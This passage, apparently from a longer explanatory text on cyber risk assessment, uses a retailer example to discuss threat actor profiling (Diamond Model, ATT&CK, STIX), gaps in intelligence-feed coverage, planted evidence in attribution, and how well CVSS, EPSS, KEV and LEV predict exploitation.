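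Hutchins and colleagues also argue that a defender needs to stop the intruder at only one phase. That is true if the intruder has to pass through all seven, but the retailer's thief installed no backdoor and needed no server to control one. A disloyal clerk would start at the last phase. The case study covers a single success, chosen by the people who achieved it, at a company with its own incident response team.

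### Grouping related intrusions

To find out whether the thief has struck before, the team needs a way to compare incidents. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), a report for the US Department of Defense, provides one. It describes each step of an intrusion as an event in which an *adversary* uses a *capability* over some *infrastructure* against a *victim*. These four features form the corners of a diamond, and the lines between them show where an analyst can look next.

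For the retailer's phishing email, the victim is the clerk and the capability is a fake login page that captures the password and the one-time code together. The infrastructure is the page's web address, its server and the sender's email account. The adversary corner is empty, as it usually is when an analyst first records an event. But the server is a lead, because if it also hosts a fake login page for another shop, the team has found a second victim and perhaps new traces.

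Each feature has its own confidence value. The team may be almost certain about the web address but only guessing at the adversary, and a single rating for the whole event would hide that difference. An empty corner is also useful because it shows the team what information is missing.

The model separates the *operator*, who carries out the intrusion, from the *customer*, who benefits from it. One customer may hire several operators with different tools. The model also separates infrastructure the adversary owns from infrastructure that belongs to someone else, such as a hacked computer. Victims usually see only the second kind. If the export at three in the morning came from a home internet connection in Leeds, the adversary most likely sent it through a hacked router there.

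Caltagirone and colleagues then group events in six steps. The analyst states the problem, chooses which features to compare, forms the groups, adds new events as they arrive, analyses the groups, and redraws them when errors appear. The choice of features depends on the problem. To find events by the same adversary, an analyst might compare network addresses, malicious files and the order of the intruder's actions, weighting each by importance. To find out which weakness attackers use most, the analyst would compare victims' vulnerabilities instead. In their illustration, 17 events and chains of events form three groups, with two events and one chain left over.

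Leaving some events ungrouped is sensible, because one wrong match makes others more likely. Two gangs might rent the same phishing kit or use the same cheap hosting company. If the retailer merges them, it will compare later incidents with features from both, so analysts have to recheck old groups.

### Turning habits into a profile

The team can now describe what the thief did in the shared vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, an attack library maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The library lists the groups that have used each technique. It arranges techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals. Phishing, for example, is a technique under the tactic of initial access. The team would record the thief's actions as phishing, then use of a valid account, then theft of data.

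This lets the team look up groups with similar habits, but a match is weak evidence of who the attacker is when the habits are common. Thousands of criminals send phishing emails and log in with the passwords they collect. An unusual sequence of steps or a rare tool would be stronger evidence.

The catalogue also helps teams build the threat model itself. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense advises them to draw a data-flow diagram, apply an aid such as STRIDE, and then look for ATT&CK techniques that would work against the critical parts. The retailer could do this for the flow between the clerks and the back office.

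What remains is judgement about intent, capability and opportunity. *Intent* is what the actor wants, *capability* is what it can do, and *opportunity* is whether this victim gives it a way in. A foreign intelligence service has plenty of capability but probably no interest in who bought a teapot. The password thief has shown all three, at least once. The team's profile might look like this:

| Part of the profile | Entry | Confidence | Basis |
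|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Money, from selling customer records | Moderate | The thief exported names and addresses, but nobody has confirmed a sale |
| Skills | Can run a phishing kit that captures one-time codes; no sign of writing exploits | Moderate | The fake page, and similar reports from two shops |
| Resources | A few people and a small budget | Low | A guess from the cheap hosting |
| Access | One clerk's account, since disabled | High | Back-office log |
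| Habits | Phishes staff, waits two days, exports at night | Moderate | One complete incident and two partial ones |

Finding no sign that an attacker writes exploits does not prove that they cannot, because an intruder with a working password has no reason to show any greater skill.

The team can share the profile in STIX 2.1 (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format published by the standards body OASIS. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises three of its fields. The type field has twelve values, including criminal and terrorist. The role field has seven, including director, sponsor and malware author. The sophistication field has seven levels, from none to strategic. Other fields cover goals, motives and resources.

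STIX also distinguishes a threat actor, the real person or group, from an *intrusion set*, the activity that analysts believe belongs together. The retailer can therefore share its three linked incidents as an intrusion set without claiming to know who is responsible. Zhang notes that the fields are labels for exchanging information and were not designed as a measuring scale. Two companies that both choose "intermediate" may have quite different attackers in mind.

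### Using profiles to set priorities

Suppose the retailer's team has profiled three actors. The first steals customer records through flaws in shops' software, the second is the password thief, and the third encrypts companies' systems and demands a ransom. The team weights them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its guess at the share of serious attacks each will commit. All three use phishing. The first and third also exploit public-facing software, such as the web shop, while the second also uses stolen accounts.

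Adding the weights of the actors who use a technique gives the share of attacks in which it should appear. The team then multiplies this by the share of attempts its defences miss. All of these numbers are invented:

| Technique | Share of attacks | Share missed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Exploiting public-facing software | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
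| Using stolen accounts | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

In 42 of every 100 serious attacks, then, the attacker would exploit public-facing software and the defences would miss it. Phishing is the most common technique but ranks last, because the retailer already stops nine in ten attempts. The retailer still needs its mail filter, because phishing would rank first if the filter got worse and the share of attempts missed rose above 0.42.

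The results are not independent, because the password thief gets accounts by phishing, and stopping more phishing would also reduce the use of stolen accounts. The calculation also leaves out how much harm each attack would do.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has published a more elaborate ranking of ATT&CK techniques because, according to its *Top ATT&CK Techniques*, defending against all of them is "simply not practical". Its *Top Attack Technique Methodology* explains the first version of the ranking, which combines three scores.

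*Prevalence* measures how often defenders have seen a technique, with recent sightings counting for more. A user sets how long a sighting keeps its full weight, how long the weight then takes to fall, and its minimum. For example, a sighting from last month might count as 1 and one from two years ago as 0.2. Because a few very common techniques would push all the others close to zero on an ordinary scale, the Center suggests giving everything in the top 10% the maximum score and scaling the rest below it.

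*Choke point* measures how many other techniques typically come just before and just after a given technique. Blocking a technique with many such links should disrupt many attacks. Process injection, running malicious code inside a legitimate program, scores high because intruders can reach it in many ways and do many things afterwards. Defacing a website scores low because it usually ends the attack. The Center's analysts counted these links by reading reports, and they call the method "highly subjective".

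*Actionability* counts the published ways to detect or prevent a technique, up to 100 detection rules and 55 security controls. The counts are capped partly because the lists contain duplicates.

If the retailer misses every use of a technique, its method moves that technique up the list, whereas the Center's method, which considers actionability, moves it down if nobody has published a remedy. For example, the Center found no detection rules or controls for rootkits (software that hides an intruder deep inside a system) in its sources. It argues that effort spent on rootkits would do more good elsewhere, though it accepts that some organisations will disagree.

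Both approaches are useful because the retailer needs to know where its gaps are and whether it can close them. Suppose better login checks would cut the share of stolen-account attempts it misses from 0.8 to 0.2, while faster patching would cut the share of missed exploits from 0.6 to 0.4. The login checks would lower the result for stolen accounts by 0.18, and the patching would lower the result for exploits by 0.14. If the two cost the same, the retailer should fund the login checks first, even though stolen accounts ranked second.

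The ranking from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense draws on much more data than the retailer's guesses. Microsoft reports that the data covers 1.1 million sightings of 184 techniques between April 2019 and July 2021. But the Center lost the information about which adversary was involved when it combined its contributors' records. Its prevalence score therefore describes the attacks those contributors saw, and a small shop may face a different mix. The Center's analysts call the top ten a starting point and warn that "Flawed inputs lead to flawed outputs".

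### How much do intelligence feeds cover?

A retailer without much evidence of its own can buy it from commercial vendors, which sell reports on named actors and lists of *indicators* (traces such as network addresses, web domains and the digital fingerprints of malicious files). High-end services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Licences generally forbid customers to share the data, so outsiders have had little chance to check it.

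Bouwman and colleagues got around this by placing a team member as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors. The intern analysed the feeds on site and shared only totals with the rest of the team. The data covered 2013 to 2018 and contained 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators. Because vendors invent their own names for actors, the team matched the names using a public list kept by Florian Roth, a security researcher. They found 22 actors that both vendors claimed to track.

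On average, the two vendors' lists for these actors shared only 2.8% of network addresses, 4.0% of domains and 2.5% of file fingerprints. The highest overlap for any actor was 21%, for network addresses. This suggests that at least one vendor missed much of what these actors did. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, the slower vendor was on average more than a month behind, although this figure comes from only a few dozen cases.

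A rough calculation suggests that each vendor may see only a small share of an actor's malicious traces. In late 2018, 13% of vendor A's indicators also appeared in vendor B's feed, while 1.3% of B's appeared in A's. If both had drawn at random from one pool of traces, B would have covered about 13% of the pool and A about 1.3%. The draws aren't random, though, because each vendor sees mainly its own customers' networks. The two could be watching different operations by the same actor, so their true coverage could be higher. Some of Roth's matches may also be wrong, in which case the comparison mixes different groups. Even so, a retailer that buys one feed shouldn't assume that it contains most of an actor's infrastructure.

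Free feeds didn't fill the gap, since fewer than 1% of the paid indicators appeared in any of the four free feeds the researchers checked. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), an earlier comparison of public and commercial feeds, also found significant limitations.

Customers seemed less troubled by this than expected. The researchers interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence, and most of them valued feeds that saved their analysts time. Small, carefully selected lists produce fewer false alarms, but the attacks they miss are much harder to notice than false alarms. If customers judge a feed mainly by its false alarms, vendors have little commercial reason to improve coverage.

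### Sensors see what they are placed to see

The feeds have *visibility bias*, meaning the evidence depends on where people have put their sensors and what those sensors can recognise. The retailer has detailed logs from its web shop and none from its customer-service telephone line, so its records will show thousands of attempted attacks on the search box but no callers impersonating customers, even if the callers do more damage.

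The Center for Threat-Informed Defense had the same problem on a larger scale. Its partners included the security company Fortinet, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare and the bank JP Morgan Chase, and each could see different things. The analysts often couldn't tell whether a technique had become more common or detection had improved. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources and found that a third of all ATT&CK techniques appeared in none of them during the period it studied. Attackers may rarely use those techniques, or defenders may rarely notice them, and it's impossible to tell which from the sources alone.

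This affects both columns of the retailer's calculation. The recorded share of attacks is too low for any technique the sensors can't detect. The share missed is even harder to estimate from logs, because a missed attack may leave no record. The team would do better to hire testers to try each technique and count how many attempts get through.

### When the evidence is planted

Attackers can also mislead analysts on purpose. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Analysts found similarities to tools used by hackers from several countries. The most striking similarity was in a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a finished program, which shows how the program was built. The record matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

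Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that this record didn't match the program it was attached to, and concluded that somebody had copied it in to incriminate Lazarus. In 2020, US prosecutors charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the attack.

An exact match of this kind would normally raise an analyst's confidence a great deal, so it was worth forging. Caltagirone and colleagues had warned years earlier that adversaries constantly practise deception and that one wrong match leads to more wrong matches. Before giving one feature heavy weight, an analyst should therefore ask how easily someone could fake it. Copying a few bytes from another group's malware is much easier than imitating the group's working habits for months.

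Many practitioners reply that an attacker's behaviour matters more than its name. Hutchins and colleagues want analysts to find out how intruders operate, with identifying them as a possible by-product. Olympic Destroyer partly supports this view. It spread through the network using stolen passwords and Windows' own administration tools, then damaged the machines it reached. Restricting administrators' passwords and keeping backups offline would have helped the defenders regardless of which country had sent it.

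In the retailer's example, this reply works only for some mistakes. Confusing the first and third actors doesn't change the ranking, because both phish and exploit public-facing software, so their weights always go into the same sums. Mistakes about the password thief can change the ranking. If that actor's weight is *w*, stolen accounts score 0.8*w* and exploited software scores 0.6(1 − *w*), which are equal when *w* is about 0.43. The team gave the thief a weight of 0.3, so if the correct weight were 0.45, the team would have the wrong technique at the top.

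Knowing who is behind an attack also helps predict what comes next, and police and prosecutors need a name. A thief after quick money may move on to an easier target after one failure. But someone who hired an operator to steal a particular company's secrets can hire another with different tools, and defences fitted to the first operator's habits may not stop the second.

Profiles built from past intrusions have the same basic limit as attack libraries because they describe only people who have already attacked somebody. Zhang criticises the Kill Chain, the Diamond Model and ATT&CK on these grounds, arguing that they are less suited to judging actors who have not yet acted. AI developers face this problem before they release a model, and some plan against tiers of attacker capability as well as the misuse cases in their own threat reports. The retailer has an easier task because people have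 been stealing from online shops for decades, but it still couldn't have used its records to predict the first attack by a clerk with a grudge.

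## How well can exploitation be predicted?

The retailer has too few records of its own to predict which flaws attackers will use next. For software that many companies run, security firms can pool their sensor data, and forecasters can look for patterns in it. Many teams still rank flaws by an older measure, the severity score that accompanies most CVEs.

### Why severity is not likelihood

That number comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains. Scores run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. Flaws that score from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated High, and those that score 9.0 or more are rated Critical.

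To score a flaw, an analyst answers fixed questions about it. Some concern how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, whether it needs special conditions, what access rights the attacker must already have, and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file. Others concern the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each answer has a set numerical weight. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, give the formulas. In version 3, for a flaw whose effects stay within the part of the system that contains it, they are:

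- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- Base score = Exploitability + Impact, up to a maximum of 10, rounded to one decimal place

Suppose an analyst scores the faulty search box. Anyone on the internet can reach it (0.85), and the attack needs no special conditions (0.77), no account (0.85) and no help from a victim (0.85). Exploitability is therefore 3.89. If a visitor could read, change and delete everything, C, I and A would each be 0.56, which gives an impact of 5.87 and a score of 9.8. If the visitor could only read the data, the impact would be 3.60 and the score 7.5.

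None of these inputs depends on whether anyone is attacking the flaw. A flaw can score 9.8 even if only three hobbyists use the program. The name "exploitability" is misleading because that part of the score measures how easy an attack is, not how often attacks happen. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) cites earlier work in which it predicted exploitation poorly. At best, about 19% of the flaws it marked as likely targets were ever exploited.

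FIRST itself warns that CVSS "should not be used alone to assess risk", as quoted in *Assessing Vulnerability Risks* by CMS, the US health insurance agency. CVSS has optional parts for current threats and a company's own circumstances, but the scores in the National Vulnerability Database generally leave them out.

Severity scores are also less consistent than their decimal places suggest. Hellsten and colleagues compared 113 flaws scored under both version 2 and version 3 of CVSS. The two scores differed by 1.5 points on average and by 5.7 at most. Akhoundali and colleagues cite research in which the same person sometimes scored a flaw differently when asked again months later.

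### How EPSS makes its forecasts

For every published CVE, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that sensors contributing data to it will detect an attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Failed attempts count, but only if a sensor detects them.

The model's inputs include the product's maker, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and any public exploit code. The developers train the model on past data that shows which CVEs attackers went on to use. It learns which features tended to come before exploitation and applies those patterns to current data. FIRST publishes new scores every day, so a flaw's score can rise from 0.01 to 0.60 when someone releases a working exploit.

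The first version used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The next two versions used boosted decision trees, according to F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that contributes data. A decision tree splits flaws into groups by a series of questions, such as whether exploit code is public and then whether the attack works over a network. Boosting keeps adding small trees as long as each new one improves the predictions. This lets a feature matter a lot for some flaws and very little for others.

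Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from the company that now develops the model, recounts most of its history:

| Version | First scores | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2021 | 16 variables, simple enough for a spreadsheet |
| 2 | March 2022 | Machine learning with over 1,000 variables |
| 3 | March 2023 | About 1,500 variables and a large gain in accuracy |
| 4 | March 2025 | Records of malware and of attacks detected on individual computers |
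| 5 | June 2026 | Better recognition of exploit code, and adjusted probabilities |

Version 5 also draws on work by Akhoundali and colleagues, who measure how popular a flaw's exploit code is on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They count, for example, how many users have starred or copied the code. Earlier versions considered whether such code existed but not how popular it was.

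A new version of the scoring model can change scores even when attackers' behaviour hasn't changed. According to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613*, one flaw's score rose from 0.09% to 0.69% on 15 June 2026, the day version 5 took over. Both scores are low, but a team that investigates everything above 0.5% would have had to start investigating this flaw. Teams that use a fixed threshold should check it whenever the model changes.

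Outsiders can't easily find out why a score changed. The developers publish their methods and the scores, but they don't publish the model or all of the data, partly because some contributors share their records only if the records stay private.

### Coverage, efficiency and the developer's own results

A team can judge any ranking by its *coverage* and *efficiency*. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the team selected for fixing. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploited. Researchers who grade threat models call these measures recall and precision, respectively. Neither means much without the other, because a team that selects every flaw gets full coverage but very low efficiency. It also helps to know the *effort*, the share of all flaws that the team selected.

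Empirical Security compared two policies on about 239,000 CVEs, using the exploitation its contributors recorded over the following 30 days. Fixing every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or more covered 74.6% of the exploited CVEs, but it meant fixing about 121,000 CVEs (50.7% of the total), of which only about 6% were exploited. With EPSS version 4, a team could get roughly the same coverage by fixing about 14,000 CVEs (6% of the total), of which 47% were exploited.

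This is an impressive saving, but the exploitation records come from the same sort of sensors that supplied the model's training data. If those sensors miss a kind of attack, the model won't learn to predict it and the test won't count that as an error. Akhoundali and colleagues suspect that the data over-represents network attacks, because attacks that require the attacker to be next to the machine are harder to detect.

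Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a rise from 0.514 to 0.633 for version 5 on a measure it does not name. The description fits the area under the precision–recall curve, which *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) used for version 3. To draw the curve, an evaluator sorts all CVEs by score and calculates coverage (recall) and efficiency (precision) for the flaws above each possible cut-off. Coverage grows as the cut-off falls, while efficiency usually shrinks. The area under the curve sums up the whole ranking in one number. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of flaws that are exploited. The company gives 0.025 for a random guess.

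The new score is 23% higher than the old one, but the gain could come from anywhere on the curve, including parts that a team with little time never reaches. Version 5 therefore doesn't necessarily catch 23% more exploited flaws. The model also didn't get worse between version 3, which scored 0.779, and version 4. Those two scores come from different periods and different exploitation records, and this measure depends heavily on how common exploitation is in the data.

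The comparison between versions 4 and 5 is fairer, because Empirical Security ran both on the same data from 4 May 2026. But it covers a single date, the company sells support for the model, and no independent check of the gain seems to have appeared. Empirical Security (2026) also says in its press release that only about one in 40 published flaws is ever exploited. That figure needs explaining, because the company had earlier counted around 12,000 exploited flaws in a typical month, which would be about one in 26 of the 318,000 CVEs in the new version.

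### Records of past exploitation

CISA's KEV catalog, started in November 2021, records past exploitation and does not forecast it. CISA adds a flaw when there is credible evidence that attackers have used it, and US federal agencies must then fix the flaw by a set date. Akhoundali and colleagues counted 1,513 CVEs in the catalog in February 2026, compared with 4,599 in a similar list from VulnCheck.

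For the retailer, a KEV entry is the best reason to move a flaw up its list. FIRST agrees that evidence of exploitation should override EPSS, according to *Introduction to EPSS*, a practitioner guide from Risk Based Prioritization. The catalog is less suitable as a scientific record, because its dates show when CISA listed a flaw, which may be long after the first attack. Staff update it by hand, mostly on US working days, so an attack discovered on a Saturday may not be reflected for two or three days. The catalog doesn't rank its entries, so it doesn't help a team choose between two of them. A flaw may also be missing only because nobody has sent CISA good evidence of exploitation.

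In May 2025, NIST proposed a way to estimate what such lists are missing. Its measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), combines a flaw's past EPSS scores into the probability that attackers have already used it. If a flaw has a probability *p* of exploitation in one 30-day window, it has a probability of 1 − *p* of getting through that window untouched. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that it got through every window, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that it did not:

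LEV = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the EPSS score at the start of each window and *w*ᵢ is that window's weight. The weight is 1 for a complete window and, for an incomplete last window, the share of its 30 days that has passed. Twelve complete windows with a score of 0.05 give 1 − 0.95¹², or about 0.46. Another window with the same score that began 15 days ago would have a weight of 0.5 and raise the result to about 0.47. NIST also described a version that uses every daily score divided by 30, so that it includes brief jumps between the starts of two windows.

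A flaw that never looked urgent may have close to an even chance of having been exploited at some point in a year. Hellsten and colleagues estimated the probability of exploitation over the coming year, using what they call the naive assumption that today's score stays constant. For their 113 flaws, the median probability rose from 0.03 over 30 days to 0.35 over 365 days.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the windows are independent, which is doubtful here, as it was for the steps in the attack tree. Imagine a group of flaws that all score 0.05. Half of them are of no interest to attackers, and the other half each have a 10% chance of being exploited in each window. The score of 0.05 is right for the group as a whole in every window. But after twelve windows, attackers will have exploited only about 36% of the flaws, rather than the 46% the formula gives, because they never exploit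 the uninteresting half.

Errors in the scores also accumulate. If the correct score were 0.02 instead of 0.05, the result after twelve windows would be 0.22, less than half the result from 0.05. LEV also estimates past events from old forecasts, which is odd when somebody may know what happened. The companies that supply exploitation records to EPSS can look up whether their sensors saw an attack. LEV is most useful to people without access to those records, who therefore can't check its estimates.

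### A test with a fixed budget

Independent researchers can test EPSS against the KEV catalog, since both are public. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested EPSS version 4 this way in November. They imagined a team that looks at each CVE 30 days after publication and has time for only 5% of them. They used archives to reconstruct the CVSS and EPSS scores from that day, so that later information couldn't affect the ranking. They excluded CVEs already in the catalog and counted how many of the selected CVEs CISA added over the next 180 days.

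The team could select 1,919 (5%) of the 38,368 CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025. CISA later added 40 of the 38,368 to the catalog. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of those 40, and the top 5% by CVSS included 5. A random 5% would have included two on average, so both scores helped, but EPSS helped much more.

The CVSS result depends heavily on how the team breaks ties. Like the search-box example, 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, which any flaw gets if it is easy to attack over a network and gives the attacker full control. Only 241 flaws scored higher, and 3 of those later entered the catalog. That left 1,678 places for the 3,743 tied flaws, 6 of which later entered the catalog. Depending on which tied flaws the team chose, it could have caught between 3 and 9 of the 40, still well below 16. Choosing at random would have caught 5.7 on average. Ties barely affected the EPSS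 result, because EPSS scores have many more possible values.

In the first quarter of 2026, however, CVSS caught 4 of the 11 CVEs that CISA later added to its catalog, and EPSS caught 3. The team could select 758 of 15,141 CVEs, and the order of the two scores depends on which of the flaws tied at 9.8 were selected. Other choices among them would have given CVSS anything from 1 to 5, and a random choice would have given it 2.6 on average, slightly behind EPSS. Martinuz and Ceravolo had decided in advance to take the earliest published first, and the last of the 758 places went to flaws published on 11 February. Three of the tied flaws that later entered the catalog were published before that date, and the fourth was published on 11 March, too late to be selected.

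With only 11 flaws to find in 2026, a difference of one is too small to show that EPSS stopped working. The 2025 result doesn't establish a general rule either, but EPSS's lead that year holds under most changes to the test. With twice the budget, EPSS caught 20 of the 40 flaws and CVSS caught 9. With a budget of only 1%, EPSS caught 8 and CVSS caught 5, although CVSS could have caught 9 if ties had been broken in its favour.

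The source of the CVSS score mattered too. The National Vulnerability Database publishes scores from its own analysts and from others, such as the product's maker. When Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded the scores from others, the number that CVSS caught fell from 5 to 1 in 2025 and from 4 to 0 in 2026. One flaw had an outside score of 9.9 a week after publication, and both methods selected it. By day 30, the database's analysts had scored it 8.8, which removed it from the CVSS list, while its EPSS score had risen from 0.035 to 0.638. CISA added the flaw to the catalog in March 2026.

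More than half of the later KEV entries were on neither list (21 of 40 in 2025 and 6 of 11 in 2026). Waiting 30 days was also too long for many flaws. In the 2025 group, 92 CVEs were already in the catalog on their decision day, more than twice as many as the 40 that CISA added afterwards. When the researchers moved the decision to day 7, there were 60 later entries, of which EPSS caught 23 and CVSS caught 14. Among the 22 that CISA listed between days 8 and 30, each method caught 10. The advantage of EPSS therefore seems smaller for flaws that attackers exploit quickly, perhaps because less is known about a flaw in its first week.

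Of the 1,919 flaws EPSS selected in this test, 16 entered the KEV catalog, an efficiency of 0.83%, compared with the 47% that Empirical Security reported. Most of the gap comes from how success was defined. Empirical Security counted any exploitation its contributors recorded, and they see thousands of exploited flaws a month, whereas the catalog gained 40 entries from the whole 2025 group. The company also scored CVEs of all ages, while Martinuz and Ceravolo looked only at new ones. A security manager who has seen only the higher figure might wrongly expect about half of the selected flaws to end up in the KEV catalog.

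### Can a low score be right?

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results. The study used 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024 to compare CVSS, EPSS, an academic score called the Exploitability Index, and SSVC, a decision tree that yields an action instead of a score. Even with ties included, the four systems' top-100 lists had only five flaws in common.

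The researchers also sorted the scores into bands and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. No pair of different systems scored above 0.03. These low values overstate the disagreement, because the researchers cut the EPSS range into ten equal bands and almost every flaw landed in the lowest one, while most CVSS scores landed near the top. Kappa would be close to zero even if both systems had ranked the flaws in the same order. Rank correlations, which compare the order, showed a weak to moderate link between CVSS and EPSS.

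A more serious criticism is that EPSS often gives too little warning. Koscinski and colleagues looked up all 1,226 CVEs then in the KEV catalog and found the highest EPSS score each had reached before CISA listed it, using one score per month from May 2021 to December 2024. Only 244, or 19.9%, had ever reached 0.5. Excluding the 275 that had no score before they were listed raises the share to about 26%. The researchers conclude that EPSS isn't reliable enough to predict exploitation by itself.

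The obvious reply is that a forecaster can give an event a low probability and be right, even when the event happens. If the forecast is a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about ten of them. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. To test this, an evaluator groups the flaws by score and compares each group's average score with the share that attackers exploited in the next 30 days. Here is an invented set of forecasts with perfect calibration:

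| EPSS score | Flaws with this score | Exploited within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 |

Attackers exploited 290 of these flaws, and only 90 (31%) had a score above 0.5. Most exploited flaws had low scores because far more flaws had low scores than high ones. Koscinski and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with good calibration. To show that the probabilities were wrong, they would also need to look at the flaws that had the same scores and were never exploited.

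Good forecasts have to be calibrated, but their scores also have to be spread out, with most of the exploited flaws near the top. A forecaster who gave every flaw in the table the same score, 290 / 11,100 or about 0.026, would be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding what to fix first. The precision–recall area depends only on the order of the flaws, so halving every EPSS score would leave the area unchanged even though the probabilities would be wrong.

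Outsiders can't easily test the calibration of EPSS, because the records that define the event it predicts are mostly private. The KEV catalog can't replace them, since it omits most of the exploitation that EPSS's data contributors see. Empirical Security says that version 5 is better calibrated than version 4, but its announcements give no figures. Until someone publishes calibration figures, the reply to Koscinski and colleagues shows only that the low scores could be right.

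It also doesn't help a team that wants a warning. *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, by Nucleus Security, which sells vulnerability management software, studied 22 of the 122 CVEs that CISA added to the catalog between October 2025 and March 2026. The median change in the EPSS score was 121 times larger after the listing than before it. This sample is small and may not be typical, and the flaw that Martinuz and Ceravolo describe had reached 0.638 well before CISA listed it. But their overall result supports the same conclusion. When EPSS was used to choose 5% of the flaws, it missed 24 of the 40 later entries in 2025.

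EPSS seems better for choosing which flaws to fix first than for warning that a particular flaw will be exploited. A retailer that can fix only one flaw in twenty will probably do better with EPSS than with CVSS. But if it ignores every flaw with an EPSS score below 0.5, it will miss most of the flaws that later appear in the catalog.

### Do other scores agree?

A September 2026 comparison by Hellsten and colleagues covers a power grid rather than office software. They rebuilt a simplified version of the network that attackers disrupted in Ukraine in 2015 and collected 659 vulnerability records for its systems. They compared CVSS, EPSS and SSVC with IronMiner, a private score that uses reports of attacks and other intelligence. IronMiner comes from Lockheed Martin, which employs half of the researchers.

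EPSS, extended to cover a year, and IronMiner ranked the flaws in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean the same order). Both correlated only moderately with CVSS. SSVC correlated weakly with most of the others. It put 621 of the 659 records in its least urgent category, and a system with so many ties can't closely match a detailed ranking.

The agreement between EPSS and IronMiner is somewhat reassuring because different teams built them. But both use signs of exploitation as inputs, so they could miss the same flaws. Lockheed Martin trained IronMiner to recognise flaws in the KEV catalog, which may partly explain why it reportedly identifies 87.3% of KEV entries. The comparison doesn't test any of the scores against later attacks, so it can't show which one a power company should use.

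Hellsten and colleagues suggest combining the scores, for example as a weighted average of CVSS, EPSS and SSVC. They admit that the weights are subjective and leave testing to future work. Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging because each system measures something different, so combining them may only add noise. Their objection seems right for a plain average, because a flaw with a severity of 9.8 and almost no chance of exploitation could get the same score as a moderate flaw that attackers use every day. The retailer would want to treat the two very differently.

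### What the forecasts leave out

An EPSS score estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited somewhere. *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits*, the security company Tenable's summary of research it sponsored, makes the related point that a flaw "exploited in the wild" isn't exploited everywhere. Suppose a flaw in the retailer's shop software has a score of 0.90. If attackers who use the flaw try one shop in 200 during the month the score covers, and one attempt in four succeeds, the retailer's own chance of a break-in through it is 0.90 × 0.005 × 0.25, or about 0.1%. The one-in-200 and one-in-four figures are invented, and EPSS can't provide real ones.

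The retailer's team therefore can't put EPSS scores into its attack tree. The 0.10 for the web flaw in that tree is the chance that an attacker who tries it succeeds, whereas an EPSS score of 0.10 is the chance that anyone anywhere tries. If the team confused the two, it would rate a flaw that is easy to exploit but that attackers rarely try as nearly harmless, even if a determined attacker had targeted this shop.

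EPSS also covers only flaws with a published CVE. An attacker who finds a new flaw can use it for months before it has a score, which presumably happened with some of the 275 KEV entries that had no EPSS score before they were listed. EPSS will also never score the mistake in the search box. The team can still work out a CVSS score for it, as in the example above, but has only its own guess of 0.10 for the likelihood.

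## How do likelihood, exposure and harm become an order of work?

Suppose a scan finds three vulnerabilities in software the retailer bought. Vulnerability A is on a test server with no connection to the retailer's other systems. B is in the web shop, and C is in the server that checks everyone's logins. For each one, the team estimates the chance that someone will successfully attack the retailer through it in the coming month, the loss that would follow, and the hours needed to fix it. The figures are invented. The percentages are not EPSS scores, which give the chance that someone tries to exploit a flaw anywhere in the world.

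| | CVSS | Chance per month | Loss | Expected loss per month | Hours to fix | Expected loss per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (test server) | 9.8 | 0.2% | $20,000 | $40 | 2 | $20 |
| B (web shop) | 7.5 | 30% | $400,000 | $120,000 | 40 | $3,000 |
| C (login server) | 8.8 | 2% | $3 million | $60,000 | 8 | $7,500 |

*Expected loss*, the probability multiplied by the loss, is the retailer's average loss over many such months. Ranking the three by severity gives A, C, B. Ranking them by expected loss gives B, C, A, and ranking them by expected loss per hour of work gives C, B, A.

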